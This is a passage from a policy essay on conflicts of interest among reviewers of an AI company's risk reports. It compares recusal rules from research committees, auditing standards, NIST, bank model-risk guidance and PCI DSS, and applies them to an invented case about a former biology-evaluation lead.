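The biosafety rule comes closest to Reviewer A's situation. Under the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines for research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, a member of a biosafety committee may not help review or approve a project in which she has been or expects to be engaged, or has a direct financial interest. Past work on the project excludes her, however long ago she did it, but she too may provide information the committee requests.

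These bars matter because the committees can stop research. An institution's officials may reject a project that an IRB has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. At OpenAI, by contrast, leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so a recusal rule for that group would protect the quality of its advice without giving it a veto.

*Identifying and Managing IRB Member and Consultant Conflicting Interest*, one university's procedure, requires a recused member to leave the meeting while the others deliberate and vote. Members must also tell the chair or a senior staff member if they believe a colleague has failed to disclose a conflict. This partly addresses the worry that biased members won't recognise their own conflicts, because colleagues can report them too.

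Joint guidance issued in 2017 by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the FDA explains how a recusal can leave a board without a quorum. A 15-member board needs eight members present to vote. If exactly eight attend and one steps aside because of a conflict, the board must postpone its vote on that project unless an alternate takes that member's place.

A member who abstains, unlike one who is recused, is still present and counts towards the eight. If a board recorded a recusal as an abstention, it could vote with too few eligible people in the room, which the guidance does not allow. The guidance also recommends that the minutes name the recused member and give the reason. The minutes must show who attended and how many voted for, against or abstained. Federal representatives may inspect them, so someone outside the board can check that the member stepped aside, though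 surveys of board members have found that some take part despite a conflict.

The regulations leave "conflicting interest" largely undefined, and one dispute shows how much depends on the definition. In 2005 the National Cancer Institute ran a central board that reviewed the Children's Oncology Group's childhood cancer trials, and some board members were also investigators in the group. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP, 2005) initially considered a member conflicted if she could reasonably expect to enrol patients in the trial later, even if she had no part in designing it. The institute objected that merely enrolling and treating patients should not disqualify anyone. It proposed excluding members who had written the trial's protocol, held a prominent role in the committee that submitted it, or would analyse or publish the data.

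OHRP accepted the narrower definition but added that a member would also have a conflict once she had identified a prospective patient for the trial or enrolled one, because from then on she was promoting the trial or actively working on it. Expecting to enrol patients no longer counted as a conflict.

This history weakens the claim that a fixed bar removes judgement from the process. People still had to decide what the bar covered, and the regulator changed its mind after hearing from those it would affect. But they debated the definition in general terms, in a letter that OHRP published for comment, and then applied it to everyone on the board. That is better than deciding each member's case just before a vote. Even the institute, which wanted the narrower rule, agreed that someone who had designed and written a protocol should not vote on it. A's role in the biology evaluation is much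 closer to a protocol author's than to that of a doctor who might enrol a patient.

OHRP's original proposal also allowed investigators with a conflict to serve as expert consultants, who would advise the board but take no part in its final deliberations or vote. The board could keep a standing group of investigators who acted only as consultants. An AI company could use its biologists this way and leave the decision to people who had not built the tests.

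### NIST's test for AI reviewers

MEASURE 1.3 of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, calls for regular assessments that involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both.

Because of that "and/or", a company can satisfy MEASURE 1.3 with its own employees, with outsiders or with both, so the provision does not require outside review. It also allows developers to take part in the assessment, and even to lead it, as long as people who were not front-line developers are involved.

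The provision also covers only people who built the AI system, whereas the conflict in the invented case comes from building the test. If A designed the biology evaluation but did not help to develop the model, the provision does not exclude her, although she would be judging her own threshold. A company that wanted to exclude her would have to extend the provision to front-line developers of the evaluation.

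NIST intends the framework for voluntary use and is revising it. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. MEASURE 1.3 doesn't concern any of these subjects, but its wording could change in the new version, so a company that relies on it should record which edition it used.

### The bars applied to the invented case

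The table shows where each of the five candidates stands if the AI company adopts the bars for its own review.

| Candidate | IIA Standard 2.2 | Research-committee rules | MEASURE 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A, former lead | Must step aside | May only answer questions | Qualifies if she did not develop the model |
| Reviewer B, built it with A | Must step aside if building it counts as responsibility | May only answer questions | Same as A |
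| Reviewer C, runs it now | Must step aside | May only answer questions | Same as A |
| Reviewer D, no tie | No bar, but lacks the expertise | May vote | Not a front-line developer of the biology test, but doubtful as an expert |
| Outside expert | No bar | May advise, or vote if appointed a member | Qualifies as an independent assessor |

Under Standard 2.2, D is the only internal candidate. But the IIA's competence standard allows auditors to take on only work they have the skills to do, or can acquire the skills to do. D is unlikely to learn enough biology in six weeks. Under the two standards together, nobody inside the company can carry out the full review.

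When a company cannot avoid an impairment, the IIA's commentary suggests reassigning the auditor, rescheduling the work, adjusting its scope or outsourcing it. Reassignment fails here because no colleague is qualified to do the whole review. The company could give the work to the outside expert and postpone the release until the expert has finished. Or it could limit the review to the protocol and the arithmetic, which D can check. In that case, the risk report should state that no independent person examined the threshold or the number of attempts, because readers would otherwise assume that the review had covered the conclusion as well as the procedure.

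A strict supporter of fixed bars would choose the delay, because the company set the release date and can move it but cannot undo A's involvement.

The reviewer could still draw on the former lead's knowledge by asking her why she chose ten attempts, what results she expected from twenty, and which alternatives she rejected. But a reviewer who does not know the field may never think to ask about attempts. A company could reduce this risk by always asking the former lead to list each choice that could have changed the result, with her reasons. She would then supply her knowledge in writing, and someone else would decide the verdict.

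The same reasoning applies to executives. Under Standard 2.2, if the head of internal audit is responsible for another function, an independent party from outside the audit department must oversee any assurance work on that function. An AI company following this example would not give an approving executive the final say on a retrospective of her own release decision. She could explain the decision, and a director who took no part in it could judge whether her explanation was adequate. At Anthropic, the two officials who now approve the risk report would have to give up approval of part of it.

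### Objections and replies

Critics of the 12-month period object that a year is very long in AI. Gomez and colleagues cite an interval of about 110 days between major models, so a year covers roughly three releases. By the time A is allowed to return, the company may have retired the models she knew, and her expertise may be out of date. A 12-month period makes sense for a company's annual accounts, but here it could waste a scarce specialist's skills.

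The objection is a good argument against a bar of fixed length, but a weaker one against having a bar at all. Models change quickly, but a threshold or scoring rule may survive from one release to the next. If it does, A's original error would affect three risk reports in a year, which makes a fresh reader more valuable. A better rule would exclude A for as long as the company used any of her tasks, scoring rule, threshold or number of attempts, and let her return once other people had replaced them all. That could take four months or four years. The company would need to keep a good record of changes, and someone other than A would have to confirm that her choices had really been replaced.

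A harder problem is that "responsible for" may not cover people who had influence without the title. Suppose a senior researcher persuaded A to run ten attempts and a manager then refused the computing time for twenty, but neither led the evaluation. A rule based only on job titles would exclude A and might admit either of them, and the company could truthfully say that its reviewer had never been responsible for the test. The same rule would also exclude a nominal head who signed the forms but decided nothing.

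The research rules handle this somewhat better. "Personally involved" covers more than formal responsibility, and the cancer institute's list included people with a prominent role in the committee that submitted the trial. AAALAC International's *Avoiding Conflicts of Interest in the Leadership and Composition of the IACUC/OB*, guidance from a body that accredits animal-care programmes, pays particular attention to people in authority, warning about conflicts when the official responsible for the institution's programme, or its attending veterinarian, also chairs the committee or conducts research. Such a person may influence colleagues even without having designed the work under review.

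An AI company could therefore bar anyone who proposed, approved or funded one of the choices under review, and use its decision records to identify them. The bar would still miss someone who influenced a choice informally, such as in a conversation over lunch, unless somebody reported it. Each extension of the bar also excludes more people who understand the work, so the company has to stop somewhere and accept an imperfect rule. Supporters of fixed bars can fairly reply that an imperfect rule still excludes the designer, who has the most obvious stake.

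The most practical objection to fixed bars is that a small team may have nobody left to review its work. An animal-care committee can have as few as three members. If two of them work on the project under review, only one remains and the full committee cannot vote. A specialist team of four at an AI company could easily be in the same position, and hiring an outsider may take longer than the company has.

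Part of the answer is to arrange substitutes early. IRBs can appoint alternates in advance, and an AI company could train a biologist from another team or clear an outside expert months before a release. In the invented case, the company would have had its reviewer in time if it had started the eight-week clearance two months earlier. A fixed bar makes the need for a substitute predictable, because managers can tell from today's staff list who will be ineligible next spring. If reviewers expect an exception whenever time is short, the company has little reason to prepare.

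Even with preparation, a company may sometimes have no independent reviewer available. A new danger may appear in a field with only a handful of specialists, and delaying a release can be unsafe if it contains an urgent security fix. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) allows auditors who cannot meet a requirement in exceptional circumstances, including shortages of resources, to take other measures that achieve the requirement's purpose, provided the head of audit documents the reasons and reports them to the appropriate people. Supporters of fixed bars can accept such an exception, with compensating controls in place of the missing reviewer, as long as the company records it as a departure from the rule and does not describe the result as an independent review.

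## The case for judging each impairment on its facts

Supporters of case-by-case judgement would probably also keep Reviewer A away from the biology evaluation. But they would first ask what she decided and how much of the current risk report depends on it, instead of deciding from her former job title alone.

Supporters of case-by-case judgement point out that conflicts of interest differ in degree. Suppose two employees each led an evaluation team within the past year. One redesigned the tasks and set the danger threshold, while the other filled in for three weeks during a colleague's leave and changed nothing. A rule barring anyone who recently held responsibility would exclude both, and in the second case the company would lose a specialist for no benefit. The same rule would admit a researcher who never worked on the evaluation but has told a conference that the new model is harmless,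 even though a bad result would embarrass her far more than it would the stand-in. No list of barred roles will catch every such person. IESBA accepts in its code that nobody can define in advance every situation that creates a threat.

Supporters also dispute that a fixed bar is easier to check. A date shows whether the company followed its rule, but not whether the rule made sense for this reviewer. A written determination sets out what the reviewer did, how much it matters and why, so a director can disagree with a particular step. Somebody can test a claim that A's choice of ten attempts per task made no difference to the result by rerunning the evaluation with twenty.

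### The threats-and-safeguards method

Accountants have developed this approach furthest. US government auditors follow it under GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, whose current revision applies to performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025. IESBA's code has nearly the same method. According to IESBA (2026), it applies equally to all of an accountant's professional activities, so it covers a company's own accountants as well as its outside auditors. In outline, the method has four steps:

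1. Identify the threats. GAO names events that can create them, such as the start of a new audit or the arrival of new people on a team. In an AI company, the equivalents would be a new draft risk report and a specialist's move to another team.
2. Weigh each threat, alone and together with the others. Under IESBA's code, a threat is more likely to be too high the more directly the reviewer's task bears on the matter in conflict.
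3. If a threat is too high, remove its cause or apply safeguards. GAO's examples include consulting an independent third party, having another organisation redo part of the work, and taking the person off the team.
4. If the threat is still too high, decline the work or stop it.

GAO requires auditors to record any threat to their independence that needs safeguards, along with the safeguards they applied, and to reassess the threat when the facts change. If the safeguards don't reduce the threat to an acceptable level, the auditors must conclude that their independence is impaired and can't just note the problem and continue.

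One person's impairment need not end the review. GAO has auditors consider how long the impairment lasted, what role the person had, and whether colleagues knew about it. If a company discovers that someone who checked two graphs had a conflict of interest, it might only need to have the graphs checked again. It would have much more to redo if that person had led the review and her director had known about the conflict.

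### What a reasonable and informed third party would conclude

Both bodies judge a threat by what a reasonable and informed third party would likely conclude. This third party is an imaginary expert who weighs all the relevant facts. In GAO's version, a threat is acceptable if the third party would probably conclude that the auditor is independent, given the safeguards in place.

The third party's expertise can protect a reviewer from unfounded suspicion, but it also keeps a company from benefiting from the public's ignorance. Most people would see nothing odd in ten attempts per task, but the third party would know that the number of attempts can determine the result.

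The test includes facts the auditor ought to have known, so a manager cannot clear Reviewer B by failing to ask what B did if he could have found out from the team's records. But the test applies only to facts available at the time, so a clearance may have been proper even if later information shows it was wrong.

Under GAO's standards, a threat to a reviewer's independence is too high if it could affect her judgement, or if it could lead the third party to conclude that her integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised. Even a scrupulously fair reviewer can fail on the second count.

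### Threats that no safeguard cures

Neither set of rules relies on judgement alone. GAO lists services that always impair an auditor's independence and prohibits auditors from providing them to the bodies they audit. For other services, the audited body must appoint someone with enough skill or knowledge to oversee the work. If it can't or won't, the auditors must treat their independence as impaired.

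This condition would be useful in AI companies, because a manager's signature beneath A's adds little if nobody else at the company understands her evaluation well enough to question her.

IESBA's general framework does not list threats that can never be cured, but it accepts that some leave no option except to decline the work. In extreme situations, an employed accountant may have to resign. GAO's standards also cover auditors whom the law puts in a conflicting role, such as a voting seat on the management committee of the body they audit. If no safeguard is enough, these auditors must modify the compliance statement in their report. An AI company could similarly bar anyone who votes on a release from later reviewing it, and still judge other conflicts on their facts.

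GAO lets auditors conduct a performance audit even if they have provided some otherwise prohibited services, as long as those services don't relate to the specific subject of the audit. An AI company could likewise exclude a reviewer from one chapter of a risk report and let her review another.

### Weighing self-review

The rules contain no formula for self-review, but five considerations matter most, and several have a basis in the two sets of standards.

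The first is how much discretion the earlier decision involved. Someone who copied a threshold from a published protocol has little of her own judgement to defend, unlike someone who chose it from a wide range of reasonable values. IESBA's example of self-review is an accountant who decides how to account for an acquisition after writing the feasibility study that supported it.

It also matters how far the present conclusion rests on that decision, and a company can sometimes calculate this. In the invented case, the model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the threshold is half the tasks. The expected share of solved tasks is about 49% with thirteen attempts and 51% with fourteen. A's choice of ten therefore keeps the model below the threshold, while a colleague who preferred fifteen would have found it dangerous. If the chance per attempt were 1%, the expected share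 would be about 10% with ten attempts and 18% with twenty, and it would take 69 attempts to reach half. Almost any sensible number would then give the same answer, so A would have much less to defend on this point. A fixed bar treats the two situations alike. (The 1% would itself depend on the tasks, so this result would not clear the person who wrote them.)

Some decisions can be checked against data. Anyone with the logs can recalculate a score, and a company can test the effect of more attempts by running them. But deciding whether the tasks resemble the hard steps in making a weapon takes expert judgement, which a reviewer's attachment to her own work can more easily influence.

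The age of the work matters because people become less attached to old work, though an old decision may still determine today's result. GAO warns that auditors who designed a reporting system meant to last for many years may appear to lack independence in later periods too. It suggests that having another audit organisation examine the affected areas may reduce the problem. By analogy, A's past role would matter less once an outside biologist had examined her design thoroughly.

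The last consideration is how much admitting a mistake would hurt the reviewer. GAO treats discovering a significant error in one's own earlier work as a self-interest threat, in addition to any self-review threat. If ten attempts were too few, any risk reports the company has published since A chose that number may also be wrong. The company can make mistakes somewhat easier to admit by treating colleagues well when they report their own errors.

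These considerations should not be averaged into a score. If a reviewer made a discretionary choice that decides the result and that nobody else can check, that is enough to exclude her, even if she made the choice years ago and has little to lose.

### Company shares

Shares need separate treatment, because a ban on holding them could exclude every internal reviewer.

GAO normally treats a direct financial interest in the audited body as a threat to independence, but it lets auditors audit a pension plan they belong to if they have no control over its investments, benefits or management, they belong to it through their present or past employment, and it is normally open to all employees in equivalent positions. Ordinary staff shares are similar in that they come with the job and give no reason to favour one colleague over another. The comparison is weaker on influence, because a favourable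 risk report may allow a release that raises the share price. IESBA specifically warns about financial interests whose value the holder's own decisions might directly affect.

The size of the interest therefore matters. If a delay reduced the share price by 2%, an employee with $300,000 in shares would lose $6,000 on paper, while an executive with $300 million would lose $6 million. IESBA looks at how much the interest matters to the particular person, so a junior researcher with all her savings in shares may have a more serious conflict than a rich colleague with a larger holding. IESBA also suggests that, where internal policies provide for it, employees disclose their interests and any plans to trade to the people who govern the organisation. Trading plans matter most when a company is preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic is, because a reviewer may hope to sell soon after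 a release.

A company can let reviewers hold ordinary staff shares, as a shared and disclosed interest, but exclude anyone from the review whose bonus depends on the release. It should also avoid creating new conflicts through pay. The IIA warns against basing an auditor's pay or performance rating mainly on the opinions of the managers whose work she reviews.

Judging each case on its facts can identify unusually large conflicts inside the company, but it cannot find a disinterested reviewer among employees who all hold shares. If they all gain from a release, adding a second reviewer with a similar shareholding does not cancel out the first one's bias, because both have reason to lean the same way.

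### Who decides and who is told

Under IESBA's method, the accountant starts by identifying and weighing her own threats, while the IIA gives more of this work to the head of audit. Under the IIA's Standard 2.3, an internal auditor who becomes aware of a possible impairment must tell the head of audit or a designated supervisor. If the head finds that the impairment is affecting the auditor's ability to work objectively, the head must discuss it with the managers of the activity under review, the board "and/or" senior management, and then decide what to do. The IIA lists working with an undeclared impairment among its examples of discreditable behaviour, alongside lying and issuing false reports.

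The "and/or" weakens the standard because, read literally, it lets the head of audit discuss the impairment with the managers whose work is under review and no one else. In the invented case, those managers could be the people waiting for the release. They need to know about A's past role because they may know facts she has left out. But the company should also require that a director be told.

IESBA says accountants generally need to disclose a conflict and obtain consent from the relevant parties. Consent may be implied if those parties knew the circumstances from the outset and did not object. This works well between a business and its accountant because the business can weigh the risk for itself, but less well for a biological weapon risk, since the people who might be harmed are mostly outside the company and can't consent. The board can accept A's conflict on the company's behalf, but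 that does not make her judgement more reliable.

If an impairment comes to light after the review and affects the actual or perceived reliability of the findings, the IIA requires the head of audit to discuss it with the managers concerned, the board, senior management or others affected, and to decide how to resolve it. GAO's requirements are more specific. Its auditors must ask whether they would have issued a different report had they known of the threat. If so, they must notify those who received the report, so that nobody continues to rely on the affected findings. They must also take any public copy off their website, post a notice of its removal, and decide whether further work is needed before they publish again.

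Suppose an AI company learns in March that the reviewer of its January risk report had written half the biology tasks. GAO's procedure would leave the January report in place if the company decided that an unconflicted reviewer would have reached the same conclusion, but it is hard to know this without a new review. The IIA's wording is safer because doubt about the report's perceived reliability is enough to require action, although it does not require the company to withdraw the report.

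Heads of audit must disclose their own impairments to the board. The standard does not specify who should decide these cases in their place, so an AI company that adopts it should name a director in advance to do so. The company should also name a director to decide cases involving the official who normally clears safety reviewers, because that official's own release decisions may come under review.

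### The invented case, chapter by chapter

Suppose the risk report has five chapters, covering the design of the biology evaluation, its results, the filter that blocks dangerous biological requests, the evaluation of computer break-ins, and the overall conclusion. The company asks a director who had no part in setting the release date to decide who may review each chapter. According to the team's records, B wrote the scoring rule and half the tasks, and later supplied the requests that another team used to test the filter. D is a security engineer who worked on none of the evaluations. All four candidates hold ordinary staff shares, and none has a bonus tied to the release.

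The first chapter defends the tasks, the number of attempts and the threshold. A made discretionary choices that determine the result and that the company still uses. B did not choose the number of attempts, so she would be reviewing less of her own work than A would, but she would still be judging her own tasks and a close colleague's decisions. C runs the evaluation and reports to the approving executive. D has no conflict but cannot assess the biology. A second reader would be a useful safeguard only if they understood the subject and had not worked on the test, and the company has no such person. The director therefore clears nobody for this chapter, and a fixed bar would have produced the same result.

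The second chapter reports the new model's scores. D can recalculate them from the logs, since this takes little discretion and no knowledge of biology. Somebody must also check whether a low score reflects a real inability or a fault, such as a laboratory tool that stopped responding. C should not do this, because C's team ran the tests. A left before the tests took place and can look for faults, provided that D checks a sample of her findings against the logs. She cannot judge whether the scores show that the model is safe, because that depends on her own threshold. B cannot look for faults, because disputes over doubtful answers would often be about B's own scoring rule.

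For the chapter on the filter, the method works clearly better than barring A from the whole report. She has the biological knowledge to judge whether dangerous requests could get through, and she had no part in building or testing the filter. B would be assessing tests based on her own requests. C did not work on the filter, but her manager is waiting to approve the release. *Exploring the IESBA Code* (2022), a guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), describes similar pressure in a case where a chief executive's "whatever it takes" approach could push a director to approve a plan. The guide treats the intimidation threat as unacceptable. C's case shows no sign of such an attitude, but the director decides that she may review the chapter only if somebody outside the executive's reporting line supervises the work and assesses her performance on it.

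The chapter on computer break-ins is simple. D has the skills and no tie to the work, while the others lack the skills.

The overall conclusion depends on all four earlier chapters, so the conflicts of A, B and C apply to it too. D can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence as stated, but cannot vouch for the biology. The director's determination follows.

| Reviewer | May review | May not review | Reasons and conditions | Reconsider when |
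|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Faults in the biology test runs; the filter | Design of the biology evaluation; meaning of its scores; overall conclusion | Chose the threshold and number of attempts, which decide the result. D must check a sample of her findings on faults. She answers questions about the design in writing. | Others have replaced both choices |
| B | None of the five chapters | All five | Wrote tasks, the scoring rule and the filter's test requests; close colleague of A; lacks security expertise. She may give written advice on the number of attempts. | Others have replaced her tasks, rule and requests |
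| C | The filter, under supervision from outside the executive's reporting line | The other four chapters | Runs the biology evaluation, reports to the approving executive and lacks security expertise | She changes manager or leaves the evaluation |
| D | Calculation of the biology scores; computer break-ins; logic of the overall conclusion | Design of the biology evaluation; the filter | No past involvement, but cannot judge the biology | D acquires the necessary expertise |

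The record also shows that all four reviewers hold shares and that no suitable person has reviewed the design of the biology evaluation, so the approving executive cannot treat their work as clearance of the whole report.

### Whether interested people can clear themselves

Critics object that a method built on judgement lets people with a conflict of interest clear themselves. Under IESBA's code, A would have to notice the threat, estimate its size, and then imagine how an impartial observer would see her estimate, and she would probably imagine one who agrees with her. IESBA warns that conscious or unconscious bias affects how accountants identify and evaluate threats, and lists overconfidence and a preference for confirming evidence among the dangers. It suggests expert advice, challenge from colleagues and training as remedies. Merely disclosing the conflict may not help much either.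 Psychologists have run experiments on whether disclosure helps.

The obvious reply is to let A supply facts and have somebody else decide. The IIA broadly takes this approach, as did the director in the invented case. The company should also compare A's account with its decision records, so that a forgotten choice is not left out.

It can also put the question to a real third party. GAO counts consultation with an independent professional as a safeguard. A university scientist could look at the number of attempts, the threshold and the approximate success rate, and say whether the person who chose them should defend them. She might not need to see the tasks. If so, she could answer without the eight weeks that the outside expert needs for full access.

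A separate decision-maker solves only part of the problem. The director has to learn how much A's choices matter from the specialists, who are A, B and C. Rerunning the evaluation with more attempts gives some independent evidence, but not on whether the tasks are realistic. Everyone inside the company, including the director, may also want the release. With four candidates and five chapters, each risk report requires twenty judgements. Most will be easy, but a busy director may start approving the difficult ones just as quickly.

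The timing of the judgement probably matters as much as who makes it. Judging case by case can offer some of the protection of a rule written in advance if the company records each specialist's decisions and conflicts when she changes jobs, and updates the record when the facts change. The company would have made A's record seven months ago, before it had a release date to protect.

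## The case for keeping the expert and adding compensating controls

Fixed bars and case-by-case judgement both leave the company without an internal reviewer for the design of the biology evaluation, because everyone who understands the design has a stake in it. A third group would let Reviewer A review it anyway, openly as its former lead, with other people checking her judgement.

Their main argument is that an expert with a conflict of interest can still find more scientific flaws than an independent reviewer who doesn't know the field. Suppose the design contains ten flaws and a disinterested biologist would find eight. A is attached to her own choices, so she misses half of those and finds four. D, who does not know the biology, might find one. The numbers are invented, but the ranking is plausible whenever the flaws lie in the science. For example, if a task skips the hardest laboratory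 step, A could notice the omission, but D would not.

An independent reviewer's signature can even do harm if the reviewer does not understand the work. Directors who see D's name under the evaluation may assume that somebody has examined the biology. If A signs and states on the first page that she designed the test, the directors at least know to treat her conclusion with caution.

The example leaves out that A is most likely to overlook flaws in choices she still believes in, such as ten attempts per task, and those choices may decide the result. The added controls therefore have to catch these flaws in particular, because more scrutiny of the report in general would not be enough.

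### Effective challenge in bank supervision

Bank regulators have faced a similar problem. Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default, and the people who understand a model best are often those who built it. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, made "effective challenge" a guiding principle for managing the danger of faulty models. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

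Effective challenge means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. A challenger has a stronger incentive to look for faults if she is more separate from the model's development. Her influence comes from formal authority, seniority and support from top management. In the invented case, D has the incentive but lacks the competence. A and C are equally competent, but A's incentive is weak and C's influence depends on an executive who is waiting to approve the release.

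Under the 2011 guidance, the people who validate a model (check whether it performs as intended) should generally have no responsibility for it and no stake in the result. But the regulators accepted that developers and users may do some of this work most effectively. In those cases, an independent party had to review that work critically and carry out additional checks, so a countersignature would not have been enough.

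At an AI company, A could rerun the biology evaluation with twenty attempts per task and write up the results. An independent biologist would then review her work and perhaps add tasks she had never seen. The regulators also wanted banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes, such as the problems objective reviewers found and the changes that followed. An AI company could keep a record of both. If years of reviews have never changed an evaluation, the reviewers probably lack competence or influence.

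The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on 17 April, replaced that text for banks. The agencies also withdrew the OCC's handbook chapter on the subject, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

In the new guidance, the agencies keep effective challenge and still ask for expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and the standing to bring about change. But the section on validation omits the earlier passage on developers and the condition attached to it. The agencies say the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk management. They still mention conflicting incentives between the groups that develop and validate models.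 They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, which does not cover generative or agentic AI.

Supporters of keeping the expert can fairly cite the change, since the regulators now put the quality of a review ahead of the reviewer's place in the organisation. But a bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones, and so discover that a developer was too easy on her own model. An AI company hopes never to see an attack carried out with its model's help, so it has far fewer chances to learn that A was too lenient. The older condition, with its independent party and additional checks, is therefore the better one for an AI company to copy.

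### Written allowances for scarce reviewers

Several standard-setters allow an organisation to depart from full independence when suitable people are scarce. They differ mainly in who must still be independent.

Control CA-2(1) in NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, calls for assessors who have no conflict of interest and do not assess their own work. NIST allows people in a system's own development, operating or management chain to assess it when the organisation is small or its structure requires this. Independent teams of experts must then carefully review and analyse the results to confirm that they are complete, accurate and reliable.

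The independent team may come from inside the organisation, and the official who authorises the system decides how much independence is enough. At an AI company, the closest equivalent to that official is the approving executive, who may want the release. A company that also allowed internal teams would do better to have a director decide how independent they must be.

NIST's allowance and the 2011 bank guidance help an organisation that has no independent people to carry out an assessment, but only if it has independent people who can judge the assessment. The invented company has no disinterested biologist for either task, so it could not meet NIST's condition from its own staff.

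ISO 19011, the International Organization for Standardization's guidelines for auditing management systems, is more lenient. Under the 2018 edition, internal auditors should be independent of the function they audit if practicable. If a small organisation cannot manage this, it should make every effort to remove bias and encourage objectivity. The guidelines do not require a second, independent team.

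An AI company should be careful about relying on that passage. ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for AI management systems, requires a company to choose auditors and conduct internal audits objectively and impartially, and its internal-audit clause has no exception for small organisations. A developer with thousands of employees is not small anyway, even if only four of them understand the biology evaluation. These audits also examine how the company manages AI, so an auditor could find every procedure in order without asking whether half the tasks is the right threshold.

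The IIA's exception for scarce resources requires more disclosure. Under Standard 4.1, the head of audit must report the circumstance, the alternative actions and their impact, as well as the reasons for departing from a requirement, so the board can see how much protection the organisation has lost.

Standard 7.1 is stricter and applies to heads of audit who also have another role in the company. If the other role is ongoing and subject to audit, the company must arrange another source of assurance, such as an outside provider who reports independently to the board. If the role is temporary, an independent third party must provide assurance while it lasts and for 12 months afterwards. An AI company that followed this example might let a specialist such as A review her own work under added controls, but would require a third party if the head of its review function had designed the evaluation.

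The Chartered IIA's *Small Internal Audit Functions Guidance and Tool Kit* defines a small function as one with three or fewer full-time auditors, though the institute thinks its advice may also suit teams of up to ten. Small functions can share work with an outside firm, borrow staff, or bring in guest auditors and subject experts. If the company's own risk or compliance team helps, internal audit must lead the work and decide its scope. If no help is available, the head of audit should narrow the scope and explain the effect to the board.

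Under this model, A would be a guest expert. Someone else would decide which questions the review had to answer, so she could not leave out the number of attempts even if she considered it settled.

### The card industry's tests for a substitute

These allowances say little about how to tell whether a particular substitute is good enough. Companies that handle payment cards have a set of tests for this. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, lets a company use a compensating control if a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting a requirement as written. The control must then pass several tests:

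- It meets the intent and rigour of the original requirement and gives a similar level of defence.
- It goes beyond what the standard already requires for the same item.
- It deals with the additional risk that comes from not meeting the requirement.
- It works now and in the future. It cannot make up for something the company failed to do in the past.

The council illustrates the second test with passwords. If a company cannot encrypt administrators' passwords in transit, it is not allowed to substitute longer passwords or a lockout after failed attempts. The standard already requires both, and neither stops an eavesdropper from reading the password. But if a vendor has not yet released an update for a security flaw, the company may divide its network, limit which devices can reach the affected system, and monitor all traffic to it. Together these measures address the danger that the update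 would have removed.

An assessor must examine every compensating control each year. *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* explains that an assessor who helped design or implement a control cannot assess it. By the same rule, neither A nor the approving executive could decide whether the controls on A's review were sufficient.

Before applying the tests, a company has to write down what the missing control was for. It can use the elements of effective challenge to do this. An independent reviewer has the knowledge to find a flaw in the evaluation, no reason to overlook it, and enough standing to get it corrected. Together, the compensating controls must provide all three. This is harder to verify than whether a network is divided, because no simple test shows that an expert's judgement was sound.

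The invented company would probably fail before it reached these tests. In their slides *All About INFI*, O'Connor and Bloomfield, two managers at the council, say that business convenience to please customers is not a constraint and that poor planning is not a valid reason for a compensating control. The company set its own deadline and started the outside expert's clearance too late. Supporters of keeping the expert should accept this result. Their case is strong when a company has tried and failed to find an independent reviewer, but weak when it did not start in time.

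### What each substitute can replace

Having a second team rerun part of the evaluation is among the easiest measures to arrange. Suppose technical faults have spoiled the scores of 10 of the evaluation's 200 tasks. If the second team reruns 40 tasks picked at random, the chance that it includes at least one spoiled task is about 90%. With only two spoiled tasks, the chance falls to about 36%. But a flaw in the evaluation's design affects every task, and a team that follows A's protocol will reproduce it. Like the longer passwords, a rerun addresses a different risk from the one the company needs to cover.

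The second team could write some of its own tasks, which would test the design as well as the scoring. The 2011 bank guidance recommended this kind of comparison, called benchmarking, but warned that similar results can be falsely reassuring. Two sets of tasks may produce similar results because both leave out the same hard step.

Criteria fixed in advance prevent a reviewer from moving the standard once she knows the result. The company records the threshold, the number of attempts and the treatment of doubtful answers before it runs the new model. Somebody other than A has to set them, or her old choices become the rule. A range of attempts is safer than a single number because A's preference for ten then no longer decides the result. The company could treat the model as dangerous if it reaches the threshold at any of 10, 20 or 40 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt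 should exceed the threshold of half the tasks at 20 and 40 attempts, but not at 10. A model with a 1% chance should stay below the threshold, since it should solve only about a third of the tasks even with 40 attempts.

A company can also appoint an internal opponent to argue that the evaluation would miss a dangerous model. This mainly changes her incentive, because colleagues expect her to object and the company can base part of her appraisal on the quality of her objections, as the 2011 guidance suggested for people who validate models. The regulators observed that users seldom challenge a result that benefits them, so voluntary comments are less dependable. The opponent must still understand the subject, and if every candidate helped to build or run the evaluation, the company can only choose the one with the smallest stake in it.

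Written dissent gives influence to people who already disagree. An employee who thinks ten attempts are too few writes down her reasons, and the text goes to the board unedited. It has to arrive before the decision to be of much use. Anthropic already sends colleagues' comments to its board, but only after two executives have approved the report. Under the card industry's tests, a company that already does this could not count it again as a substitute for an independent reviewer, though it could count an earlier deadline for the comments. Dissent also depends on someone noticing the problem, so the board will receive none if everyone who understands the evaluation trusts A's design.

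Circulating work widely within the company, as Anthropic also does, may reach a specialist whom nobody thought to ask. But it gives readers little incentive to check the difficult parts, because each can assume that somebody else has done so. The company could improve it by asking individual readers to answer specific questions.

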